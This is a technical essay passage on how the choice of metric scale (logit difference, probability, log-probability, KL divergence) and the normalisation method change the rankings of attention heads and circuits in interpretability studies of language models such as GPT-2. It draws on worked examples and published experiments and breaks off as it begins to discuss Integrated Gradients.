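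Suppose the names together have 50% of the probability and the logit difference is 3.56, GPT-2 small's average on IOI. Component G lowers the logit difference to 1.56 and leaves the names' combined probability at 50%. Component H lowers the logit difference only to 3.06, but also lowers the names' combined probability to 30% by moving probability to other words.

| Scale | Effect of G | Effect of H | Ranked first |
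|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | −0.5 | G |
| Log-odds | −0.30 | −0.86 | H |
| Probability | −7.3 points | −20.0 points | H |
| Log-probability | −0.16 | −0.53 | H |
| KL divergence | 0.054 | 0.089 | H |

(The KL row assumes that the other words keep their relative probabilities.)

Log-odds, log-probability and probability give the same ranking in this table, and they always will on a single prompt with signed effects, because the probability of "Mary" is the same increasing function of its log-odds whatever the vocabulary size. Additional tokens can make these three scales rank components differently from logit difference, the bare logit and KL, but not from one another.

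Averaging over more prompts like this one wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because G mainly affects which name the model ranks higher, while H mainly affects whether it outputs a name at all. Wiegreffe and colleagues give another reason to use probability here: it separates changes specific to the answer tokens from general trends across all tokens.

### Normalised effects

The logit difference gives a change of 1 the same weight on every prompt. But researchers often divide the change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, or by the clean logit difference, to report a percentage. If they divide on each prompt before averaging, a change of 1 counts more on prompts where the divisor is smaller. Dividing after averaging keeps the weights equal.

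Let e be a component's effect on one prompt and g the gap for that prompt. The researcher can divide first and then average:

mean of ratios = average of (e / g).

Or the researcher can average first and then divide:

ratio of means = (average of e) / (average of g).

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a mean of ratios. For each IOI prompt, they computed the fraction by which a patch reduced the clean logit difference, then averaged these fractions. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how Mistral and Gemma models solve small logic problems, used a ratio of means. It averaged the patched logit differences over prompts, usually 60, then rescaled the average so that 0 meant no effect and 1 meant a complete switch to the other prompt's answer.

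In the first example, with clean logit differences of 6 and 0.5, the two methods give opposite rankings:

| Calculation | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | (4/6 + 0) / 2 = 33% | (0 + 2/0.5) / 2 = 200% | B |
| Ratio of means | 2 / 3.25 = 62% | 1 / 3.25 = 31% | A |

Both rows use the logit difference, the same interventions and the same prompts. The ratio of means divides every component's average by the same number, so normalising doesn't change the ranking if that number is positive. The mean of ratios divides each prompt's effect by that prompt's g, which gives the second prompt 12 times the weight of the first.

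A reasonable argument for those weights is that if the model only slightly prefers "Mary" on some prompt, a component that removes this preference has removed all of the behaviour there, and the mean of ratios counts this as a 100% effect. But 1/g has no upper limit. If the second clean logit difference were 0.05 and B still lowered it by 2, B's average would rise from 200% to 2,000%. With a clean logit difference of −0.05, it would be −2,000%.

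Adding prompts doesn't necessarily stabilize the mean of ratios. If prompts with logit differences near zero keep appearing, and the effects on those prompts don't shrink too, the mean never settles because a new prompt occasionally outweighs all the earlier ones. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of IOI prompts, so a large sample is likely to include some with a logit difference near zero.

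*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports such ratios for single prompts. Wu and Barez searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for circuits that explain its answers to individual multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measured the model's output as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Their normalised score is the circuit's output minus the corrupted output, divided by the gap.

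| Question | Clean output | Corrupted output | Circuit's output | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

(The outputs are rounded, so recomputing the scores from them gives slightly different values.)

For question 1, the gap is only 0.12, so a moderate difference in output more than doubles the score. For question 2, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, which makes the gap negative and reverses the sign of the score. As a result, the circuit scores 1.32 even though it does worse than the model does on either prompt.

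Wu and Barez replace this with the bounded score in the last column. It is 1 minus the circuit's distance from the clean output, measured in gaps, with a minimum of 0. The minimum prevents one prompt from dominating the average, but it also gives the same score of 0 to a circuit that misses by one gap and a circuit that misses by ten.

Wu and colleagues found the same instability in GPT-2 small. For one subject-verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 connections came within 0.27 of perfect faithfulness (a normalised score of 1), but larger circuits missed it by as much as 80. The extreme values clustered on prompts where the full model's own gap, which the normalisation divides by, was close to zero. Without that division, the difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. The researchers conclude that the normalisation causes the extreme scores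 and that the circuits are mostly fine.

They also found that on prompts with larger gaps, the most important connections contribute much more, but the minor ones contribute only slightly more. Minor connections therefore make up a larger share of the total on prompts with small gaps. A mean of ratios gives those prompts more weight than a ratio of means does, so it should rank minor connections higher.

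Other denominators cause similar problems. For arithmetic problems in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tested a measure from earlier work that includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by the answer's probability in the corrupted run. When they corrupted the problem by replacing its numbers, that probability was usually tiny, so dividing by it magnified the differences between MLP layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

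A mean above 100% is also easy to misread. Makelov and colleagues patched single directions within a component's activation to make GPT-2 small output the wrong name. A 100% reduction in the model's preference for the right name means it no longer prefers either name. They interpret an average above 100% as a sign that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. But one of their patches averaged 111.5%, and the model output the wrong name only 45.1% of the time. A few large ratios could produce this result, and so could prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name to the right one but output another word.

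*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the formula for the IOI score as a percentage for a single input, and the result can fall outside the range 0 to 100. According to Wu and colleagues, papers have differed in how they extend such a score to a set of prompts. A paper that reports a normalised effect should therefore state whether it divided before or after averaging. Dividing after averaging, which gives the ratio of means, is the safer default for ranking because the denominator is then the average gap, which is rarely near zero on a task the model can do.

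### A test for every increasing scale

A researcher can find out whether averaging could reverse the ranking of two components without trying scales one by one. Suppose the researcher tests components A and B on the same prompts in the two-token model and stores the logit difference after each intervention. On any given scale, both components have the same mean baseline, so A has the larger mean fall exactly when its post-intervention values have the lower mean.

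Every increasing function of the logit difference ranks A at least as high as B if and only if, when both sets of values are sorted from lowest to highest, each of A's values is no higher than B's value in the same position.

1. Suppose A's sorted values are nowhere above B's. Applying an increasing function to both lists preserves this, position by position, so A's mean can't be higher than B's.
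2. Suppose A's value is above B's in some position. Choose a threshold between the two values, and a scale that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. More of A's values than B's lie above the threshold, so A has the higher mean and the smaller fall. Replacing the step with a very steep slope gives a strictly increasing scale with the same result.

In the first example, the sorted values cross:

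| Position | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Highest | 2 | 6 |

A's value is higher than B's in the first position and lower in the second, so A ranks first on some increasing scales and B ranks first on others. With a threshold at 4, A ranks first because it moves one prompt below 4 and B moves none. With a threshold at 0, B ranks first because only B moves a prompt below 0.

Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model prefers the right name, is the scale with its threshold at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using such all-or-nothing scales to explore a model, because they can give all the credit to whichever component happens to push the output over the threshold. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

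A threshold doesn't always change the order, however. Makelov and colleagues reported the mean reduction in logit difference for eleven interventions, and how often each made the model output the wrong name. The two measures give the same order, except that the three weakest interventions tie at 0.0% on the second, while their mean reductions were 2.2%, 0% and −8%. Intervening on one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average but produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They consider an effect of that size important because several such components together could change the answer.

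Economists call the condition on the sorted values first-order stochastic dominance, and use it to compare groups on scales that have an order but no natural unit. In happiness surveys, for example, people answer "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and nothing fixes the distances between these answers. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that the usual statistical models can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' variances are exactly equal. Otherwise, stretching the scale can reverse the result. Bond and Lang tested the conditions for a ranking that doesn't depend on the scale in nine prominent areas of happiness research, and rejected them.

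Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they can observe the underlying values and choose among a handful of scales. If the sorted values cross, some increasing scale reverses the ranking, but it may be one that nobody would use, so researchers can compare the components directly on the two or three scales of interest. With only a few hundred prompts, a crossing in one or two positions at the end of the list may also be due to chance. If the values don't cross, researchers don't need to check any other increasing scale for those prompts.

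The test needs only the stored output for each prompt, so it requires no additional runs of the model. Comparing all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes little time. In a real vocabulary, a researcher can apply the test to the log-odds of the right answer. The test then covers log-odds, log-probability and probability, but not the logit difference, which can rank components differently even on a single prompt.

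The test doesn't cover KL either, because KL also depends on each prompt's logit difference before the intervention. Suppose two prompts have clean logit differences of 4 and 1. Component I lowers them to 1 and −1.2. Component J lowers the first to −1 and leaves the second at 1. The sorted values are −1.2 and 1 for I, and −1 and 1 for J, so every increasing function of the logit difference ranks I at least as high as J. But the mean KL is 0.40 for I and 0.60 for J, because J reverses an answer to which the model gave high probability, and such reversals produce a large KL.

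In the two-token model, KL ranks two components in the same order as the other scales under a stricter condition, which compares them prompt by prompt without sorting. Both components must lower the logit difference, and the same one must lower it at least as far as the other on every prompt. A mean of ratios also gives this order under that condition if all the gaps are positive.

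## Experiments that compared rankings across scales

Reversals like those in the artificial examples also occur in trained language models. A few studies have changed the scale while keeping the model, prompts and interventions fixed, which shows how much a ranking depends on the scale.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

Meng and colleagues measured effects in probability when they concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact at the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both probability and logit difference. They chose 145 pairs of similar prompts from the original data and used one prompt in each pair as the corrupted version of the other, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". They also tried the original corruption, which adds Gaussian noise to the encoding of the subject. In each patched run, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at one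 token position.

The table gives the effect at the last token of the subject divided by the effect at the middle tokens of the subject.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under Gaussian noise, the last token matters more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less when measured by logit difference. When another subject replaces the original, the last token ranks first on both scales, but by very different margins. Changing the scale changes the ratio by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, while changing the corruption changes it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5.

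Part of the gap probably arises because an improbable answer's probability grows almost exponentially with its log-odds, which exaggerates the larger of two effects. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. In the two-token model, a ratio of 1.22 becomes 4.33 only if the patches raise the logit difference by about 6.7 at the middle tokens and 8.1 at the last one, from a very low baseline. Restoring five of GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers at one position is unlikely to do that much.

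The mix of prompts is a plausible cause of the rest. GPT-2 XL answered only 49.0% of these prompts correctly even without corruption. If the model never gives "Paris" much probability, a patch can fully restore the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" but add almost nothing to the average effect in probability. Prompts where the model gives the correct answer high probability dominate that average, while the average effect in logit difference also reflects the other prompts.

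The experiment supports a weaker version of the original claim, that the last token of the subject matters at least as much as the middle ones, provided that the corruption is a realistic prompt. It does not establish which ratio is right.

### How a low baseline hides a negative head

On IOI, Zhang and Nanda patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and checked which heads of the known circuit passed their threshold of two standard deviations. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", all the scales detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two induction heads. Logit difference and KL divergence also detected both negative name movers, but probability missed one of them, head 11.10.

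The miss follows from the baseline:

1. "John" is the right continuation of the corrupted prompt, so "Mary" has a probability of only 0.03 before any patch.
2. In the clean run, head 11.10 lowers the logit of "Mary". Patching in its clean activation therefore pushes down a probability that is already small.
3. The probability can't go below zero, so the effect can't exceed 3 percentage points in that direction, however strongly the head acts. A head that raises the logit of "Mary" has up to 97 points of room.
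4. The threshold depends on the spread of the effects of all heads. A few large positive effects widen the spread, and a negative head with at most 3 points available may then fail to reach the threshold.

The next table shows how much room a component has from this baseline, and from the baseline of 0.0005 that another corruption leaves.

| Change in the log-odds of "Mary" | Baseline 0.03 | Baseline 0.0005 |
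|---|---|---|
| +3 | +35.3 points | +0.94 points |
| +1 | +4.8 points | +0.09 points |
| −1 | −1.9 points | −0.03 points |
| −3 | −2.8 points | −0.05 points |

When the baseline probability is 0.03, a component that lowers the log-odds by 3 changes the probability less than one that raises them by 1. When the baseline is 0.0005, a negative component can lower the probability by at most 0.05 percentage points, so a strong negative component is hard to distinguish from an inactive one in a ranking by probability.

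KL divergence has no such floor here, because in denoising it measures distance from the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of about 0.49. Its formula multiplies that clean probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the patched probability. Each time a patch halves the probability of "Mary", this term grows by about 0.34, even when the probability is already close to zero.

A different corruption can also remove the problem. With Gaussian noise, probability detected both negative name movers, but both probability and KL gave a large negative effect to head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that helps with the task on clean prompts. Logit difference gave it a smaller negative effect. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks this head, since it sits in the first layer and reads the noised encodings directly, and changing the scale would not fix that.

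"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Probability can miss these components because it cannot fall below zero, so their effect barely shows when the right answer's probability is already near zero. This argument is convincing by itself. Agreement with the known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is weaker support, because Wang and colleagues used logit difference to find that circuit.

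### Logits and probabilities in multiple-choice answers

The same floor is one reason Wiegreffe and colleagues kept logits alongside probabilities in their study of multiple-choice questions. A component can demote an answer by giving it a lower logit than most tokens, but after softmax both the demoted answer and an average token have probabilities near zero. The researchers also value logits for being additive, but keep probabilities for the advantages described earlier and treat the two scales as complementary.

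Their patching experiment used two versions of each question, such as one with the right answer at A and one with it at B, and the model had to answer both correctly. They stored the residual stream at the last position for the B version and patched it into the A version, one layer at a time, then recorded the logits and probabilities of all four options. One of their tasks needs almost no knowledge because the prompt contains the answer: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"

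Patching layer 24 of Olmo 7B Instruct switched the model's answer on this task, while patching earlier layers did not. Layer 24 also had the main effect on HellaSwag, a harder benchmark about how a passage continues. Layers 22 and 23 had small effects on that benchmark too.

A result this sharp depends little on the scale, because nearly complete effects are large on any scale and absent ones are small. Each patch replaces everything the model has written at the last position up to that layer, so the effect goes from slight to nearly complete within a few layers. The choice of scale matters more for single heads and MLP layers, which usually have moderate effects.

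### Which bracket, or whether to close one at all

Researchers usually choose the wrong token for a logit difference before they know which mistakes the model makes. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies a task where the usual comparison leaves out the most common mistake. Pythia-1B reads a string of nested brackets of four types, and the researchers score its prediction wherever the next token is a closing bracket. The correct bracket matches the most recent one that is still open.

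Singular learning theory studies how far a model's parameters can move before its predictions change. Ji and colleagues compared this kind of sensitivity with the effect of ablating each of a model's 144 heads and MLP layers. They used several scales for different parts of the work, including the contrast (the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a random wrong one) and accuracy (the share of positions where the correct closing bracket is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary). To compare ablation with their geometric measure of sensitivity, they used KL divergence because neither it nor the geometric measure can be negative, whereas a change in the contrast can.

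At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions, an opening bracket at 31.0%, another closing bracket at 6.0% and some other token at 3.5%. An opening bracket was a legal continuation at 89% of positions, so most of these errors were reasonable guesses about the next token. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86.0% of the time.

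The model must therefore predict both whether a bracket closes and which type it is. The contrast measures only the prediction of type because, as Ji and colleagues point out, a change common to all closing brackets cancels out.

KL divergence can be split along the same line. If c is the probability that the model gives to closing brackets as a group, then

KL = KL(close or not) + c × KL(among closing brackets) + (1 − c) × KL(among other tokens).

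The middle KL term, without its factor c, is a conditional KL, which compares the two distributions after rescaling the probabilities of the closing brackets to add up to 1. Full KL and conditional KL can rank components differently. Suppose the model gives 54% to the right closing bracket, 2% to each of three wrong ones and 40% to a single kind of opening bracket. Removing component K shifts probability from all closing brackets to the opening bracket, leaving 36% on the right closing bracket and 60% on the opening one. Removing component L leaves the opening bracket at 40% but lowers the right closing bracket to 42% and raises each wrong one to 6%.

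| Scale | Effect of removing K | Effect of removing L | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | 0.081 | 0.070 | K |
| Conditional KL | 0 | 0.116 | L |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −0.41 | −0.25 | K |
| Contrast | 0 | −1.35 | L |
| Top prediction | becomes wrong | stays right | K |

K affects whether the model closes a bracket and L affects which one it closes. Log-probability gives the same ranking as cross-entropy because cross-entropy is the negative of the average log-probability.

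The choice of scale matters for the circuit that Ji and colleagues identified. To find candidates, they ablated components and then restored them until the model recovered 80% of the clean contrast. They then used attention patterns and further interventions to assign roles to 26 components. A component that affects only whether the model closes a bracket could have a large KL effect and still be missing from the candidates. Leaving it out would be a mistake if the circuit is meant to explain accuracy, but not if it is meant to explain how the model picks the bracket type.

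Ji and colleagues also provide evidence on whether the KL of a small intervention, which follows the variance formula, predicts the KL of a full ablation. At 148 points in training, they scaled each component's output by a fraction of a percent, computed the curvature of KL from the result, and compared it with the KL after removing the component. For the median component, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 after adjusting for shared trends such as the model's overall loss. So curvature predicted the order of a component's ablation effects over time very well, though it need not predict their size. Each correlation follows one component through training, so the result doesn't show that curvature would rank different components equally well.

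At the final checkpoint, the rankings of all 144 components by a geometric estimate and by ablation had a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The choice of prompts can therefore greatly affect how well the two rankings agree, even within one model and on what is nominally the same skill.

### Ranking whole circuits

The scale also determines which of two circuits looks better. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations outside it and checking how well the circuit still reproduces the model's output. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of the same size.

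They define the better circuit, B, as the one whose answers more often agree with the full model's answers on 100 test prompts. The model's mistakes count as answers to reproduce. If Q is this agreement and F is the faithfulness score on 100 other prompts, the score misranks B and the worse circuit W when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The experiments used three scores computed from the same runs. The first is the KL divergence from the full model, negated so that higher is better. The second, the logit difference, is the mean logit of the correct answers minus the mean logit of the other answer options. The third, the probability difference, is the total probability of the correct answers minus that of the other options.

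Geng and colleagues used four tasks from earlier work on language models: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, completing a Python docstring, and predicting the letters of an acronym. They made one pool of circuits by swapping parts of each published circuit for parts outside it. This pool involves no search, so any misranking in it comes from the evaluation. They made another pool by running four automated discovery methods, including ACDC, 30 times each per task. They compared each discovered circuit with others from the same method and with the published circuit.

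The next table gives the percentage of pairs that each score misranked when activations from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit. This table and the later ones leave out pairs that include the published circuit. The rates for discovered circuits combine the four methods.

| Task | Edited: KL | Edited: logit difference | Edited: probability difference | Discovered: KL | Discovered: logit difference | Discovered: probability difference |
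|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 20.7 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 16.6 | 9.0 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 6.3 | 52.9 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.8 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| All four | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 17.6 |

The rates range across discovery methods from 13.2% to 24.4% for KL, 8.4% to 23.5% for logit difference, and 8.6% to 23.8% for probability difference.

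No scale does best in every case, but logit difference has the lowest rate on IOI in both pools, and probability difference has the lowest rate on greater-than in both. Wang and colleagues originally chose logit difference for IOI, and Hanna and colleagues chose probability difference for greater-than. Logit difference suits IOI because the correct answer has one natural competitor. Greater-than has many possible endings, and averaging their logits gives an ending the model would never output as much weight as a likely one. Summing their probabilities gives most weight to the most likely endings.

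The rate of 52.9% on the docstring task is worse than chance. A likely reason is that Geng and colleagues take probabilities from the whole vocabulary without rescaling them to sum to 1 over the answer options. Suppose one circuit gives 10% to the right option and 30% to the wrong ones, for a score of −0.2. A circuit so badly damaged that it gives almost no probability to any option scores close to 0 and ranks higher. The published docstring circuit agrees with the full model on only 34% of answers, so circuits that prefer a wrong option are probably common in this pool.

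The study also includes ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of semi-synthetic models whose internal computation is known. Among circuits discovered in these models, logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference. Many of these circuits already agree with the model on nearly every answer. Once the answer is settled, logit difference keeps growing with the margin, while probability hardly changes. This flattening hides effects when a researcher ranks components, but it may help when the aim is to predict which answer scores highest.

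The misranking rates also depend on how much the circuits in a pool differ. The edited pool contains circuits with a single replaced part and circuits with three quarters of their parts replaced, which most scores distinguish. When only circuits with one replaced part were compared, which is closer to ranking individual components, KL misranked 25.7% of pairs on IOI, 17.0% on docstring, 16.6% on acronym and 11.0% on greater-than.

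### Agreement between scales as evidence

The counts that Geng and colleagues report also show whether a ranking is more reliable when the scales agree, because all three scores come from the same runs. The table below covers the four language-model tasks. It leaves out pairs with equal answer agreement and combines results for all three ways of replacing activations: with values from other prompts, with averages and with zeros.

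| Basis for choosing a circuit | Wrong choices, edited | Wrong choices, discovered |
|---|---|---|
| KL alone | 18.7% | 34.3% |
| Logit difference alone | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Probability difference alone | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| All three, when they agree | 7.1% | 20.6% |

Requiring all three scores to agree substantially reduces the error rate but leaves many pairs undecided. The scores agreed on 57% of the edited pairs and 49% of the discovered ones. Among discovered circuits, one agreed choice in five was wrong, which is still a high error rate, and the errors can be large. Among edited circuits, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 5,809 comparisons, and in 2,378 of these it matched the model at least 5 percentage points less often than the better one. Many comparisons share a circuit, so they are not independent trials, and these figures describe only the circuits in the study.

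### Answer agreement is also a scale

Geng and colleagues judge faithfulness scores against answer agreement, which is itself a choice of scale and, like accuracy, is all-or-nothing. A misranking therefore shows only that a score disagrees with an all-or-nothing scale, not that it picked the wrong circuit.

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 40% on every prompt. One circuit gives "Mary" 49% and another gives 99%. The first never matches the model's top answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.024, while the second always matches it and has a KL of 1.18. By the definition above, KL misranks this pair. That judgment is right for a researcher who wants to predict the model's top answer, but not for one who wants to reproduce its uncertainty.

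Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves it the same, but they argue that what matters is whether the disagreement between rankings causes a large loss in practice. With replacement activations from other prompts, the loss is often small. For discovered circuits on the four language-model tasks, the median loss from choosing the worse circuit because it had the better KL score was 0.67 percentage points, and the loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. They tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300.

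Some of these reversals would occur even if the yardstick and the score used the same scale, because the two come from different prompts. Many of the circuits differ by so few answers that chance could easily determine which one counts as better.

The measure used to evaluate circuits also varies between tasks. On greater-than, a circuit is counted as correct whenever its predicted year is later than the starting year, whatever the full model predicted. The probability-difference score captures nearly the same thing without the threshold, which may contribute to its low error rate on this task. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on either evaluation measure doesn't show that a circuit uses the same mechanism as the model.

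### Errors that come from the intervention

Changing what replaces the activations outside a circuit can matter much more than changing the scale. The next table gives misranking rates, in percent, for edited circuits on two tasks.

| Task | Scale | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 2.9 | 8.3 | 78.7 |
| IOI | Probability difference | 9.8 | 7.8 | 74.4 |
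| Greater-than | KL | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Greater-than | Logit difference | 9.2 | 11.1 | 24.6 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 2.7 | 4.7 | 29.7 |

On IOI, logit difference has the lowest error rate of the three scales when the intervention substitutes activations from other prompts. It has the highest when the intervention substitutes zeros, getting the order wrong almost four times in five. On greater-than with zeros, KL has the highest error rate. It is therefore hard to recommend a scale without specifying the intervention. The comparison is somewhat unfair to averages and zeros because Geng and colleagues always measure answer agreement with activations from other prompts. Part of the increase in error for averages and zeros comes from using one intervention for the score and another for answer agreement.

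Geng and colleagues attribute some of the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still take input from the parts outside it, so replacing the outside activations gives the circuit inputs it would not receive in the full model. A circuit can then score well because the replacements happen not to disrupt it.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL misranked on both sets of prompts. In 53 of these pairs, both circuits came from an automated method. In the other 47, one was the reference circuit for its task, meaning the published circuit or, in InterpBench, the known one. They then restored some of the full model's activations outside the circuits while keeping the circuits and the scale the same. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration made KL rank the better circuit higher on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the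 eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the intervention contributes to the errors, since nothing else changed, but it doesn't show how much. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and Geng and colleagues did not check how often a restoration of the same size would reverse a ranking that was already correct. Many pairs were also close, so any modest disturbance might have changed their order.

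## Scale in gradient-based attribution

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the model also has 32,491 connections between components, and larger models have far more. Researchers therefore often estimate patching effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. The choice of scale affects these estimates differently from exact effects, because a gradient depends on the scale only through its slope at one point.

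### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the model as a straight line near the run that the researcher wants to patch. Let y be the output on the chosen scale, a the component's activation in that run and a* its activation in the other run. Then

estimated effect = (a* − a) · ∂y/∂a,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. A forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component at once. For patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000 times.

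On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimate accurate for head outputs but inaccurate for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where a patch makes a large change. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to connections and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Their estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects on the docstring task, but EAP still recovered the published circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates, which a researcher can then test with exact patching.

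### The gradient of each scale

A component affects the output through the logits, so by the chain rule

∂y/∂a = Σ ∂y/∂z(b) × ∂z(b)/∂a,

summed over all tokens b. Only the first factor depends on the scale. For log-probability it takes two steps to derive:

1. log p(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(b)). The derivative of the second term with respect to z(b) is exp(z(b)) divided by the sum, which is p(b).
2. The derivative of log p(r) is therefore 1 − p(r) for the right token's own logit and −p(b) for any other.

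By the chain rule, the gradient of p(r) is p(r) times the gradient of log p(r), and the gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of log p(r) divided by 1 − p(r).

| Scale | Gradient for the right token's logit | Gradient for another token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Bare logit | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 1 | −1 for r′, 0 for the rest |
| Log-odds | 1 | −p(b) / (1 − p(r)) |
| Log-probability | 1 − p(r) | −p(b) |
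| Probability | p(r) × (1 − p(r)) | −p(r) × p(b) |

The last three rows differ only by factors that are the same for every component. Log-odds, log-probability and probability must therefore rank all components identically when the gradients are taken at one point, for one prompt and one output token.

This holds even for rankings by absolute size, which can differ between scales when effects are computed exactly. In the earlier example with a starting logit difference of 2, component E lowered it by 2 and component F raised it by 3. E ranks first by exact change in probability, at 38.1 points to F's 11.3. The first-order estimates are 21.0 points for E and 31.5 for F, so F ranks first, as it does by logit difference. The estimate for F exceeds the 11.9 points by which the probability can still rise, because a linear approximation has no upper limit.

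With more than two tokens, the logit difference can still give a different order. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a result about heatmaps for image classifiers that shows how the scales are related. Translated to tokens, the first-order score by log-probability is

Σ p(k) × (score by the logit difference between r and k),

summed over every competitor k. As with the log-odds, the likeliest competitors count most. If "John" were the only serious competitor, log-probability and logit difference would give nearly the same ranking.

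The bare logit has the same flaw in gradient-based attribution as it does under exact patching. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two networks can produce identical probabilities while their logits differ by a shift common to all classes. If that shift depends on the input, the logit gradients also differ, so the two networks get different explanations even though their probabilities are identical.

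### Adding up over prompts

All components on a prompt share the multiplier p(r), but it differs between prompts, so the scales can rank components differently when effects are averaged over prompts. The next table gives the size of the mean effect for components A and B from the earlier example, both exact and estimated from the gradient at the clean run. A lowers a clean logit difference of 6 by 4 on one prompt, and B lowers a clean logit difference of 0.5 by 2 on the other.

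| Scale | A, exact | A, estimated | B, exact | B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 5.8 points | 0.5 points | 22.0 points | 23.5 points |
| Log-probability | 0.062 | 0.005 | 0.614 | 0.378 |
| KL divergence | 0.057 | 0 | 0.236 | 0 |

At a logit difference of 6, both probability scales are almost flat, and the gradient does not reflect their steeper slope at lower logit differences. The estimate for A is about a twelfth of its exact effect. If A lowered the logit difference on the first prompt by 9 instead of 4, its exact mean effect on probability would be 47.5 points, well above B's, but the estimate would be only 1.1 points. The estimated ranking would then place A below B, contrary to their exact effects on the same scale.

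*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes EAP using the log-probability of the correct answer, with the gradient taken on the clean run. It warns that the estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero, as it is when the model is confident in the correct answer. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run instead, as Nanda does, mostly avoids this problem for log-probability but not for probability, which is flat near both 0 and 1.

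### Why KL divergence gives no first-order signal

The zeros in the KL row are exact. If P is the clean distribution and Q the patched one, only the term −Σ P(a) log Q(a) depends on the patch. Using the gradient of log-probability from above,

∂KL/∂z(b) = Q(b) − P(b).

Before any patch, Q equals P, so all of these derivatives are zero and every component scores zero, however much the output depends on it. Syed and colleagues argue more briefly that KL is never negative and is zero at the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The variance formula also implies this, because it has KL growing with the square of the change when the change is small.

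Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using each task's own scale, such as logit difference for IOI. Another solution is to start from the corrupted run, where Q is the corrupted distribution and Q(b) − P(b) is large for exactly the tokens whose probabilities the corruption changed.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017 for attributing a prediction to parts of the input, replaces the gradient at one point with an average along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input x₀, such as a row of zeros, to the actual input x:

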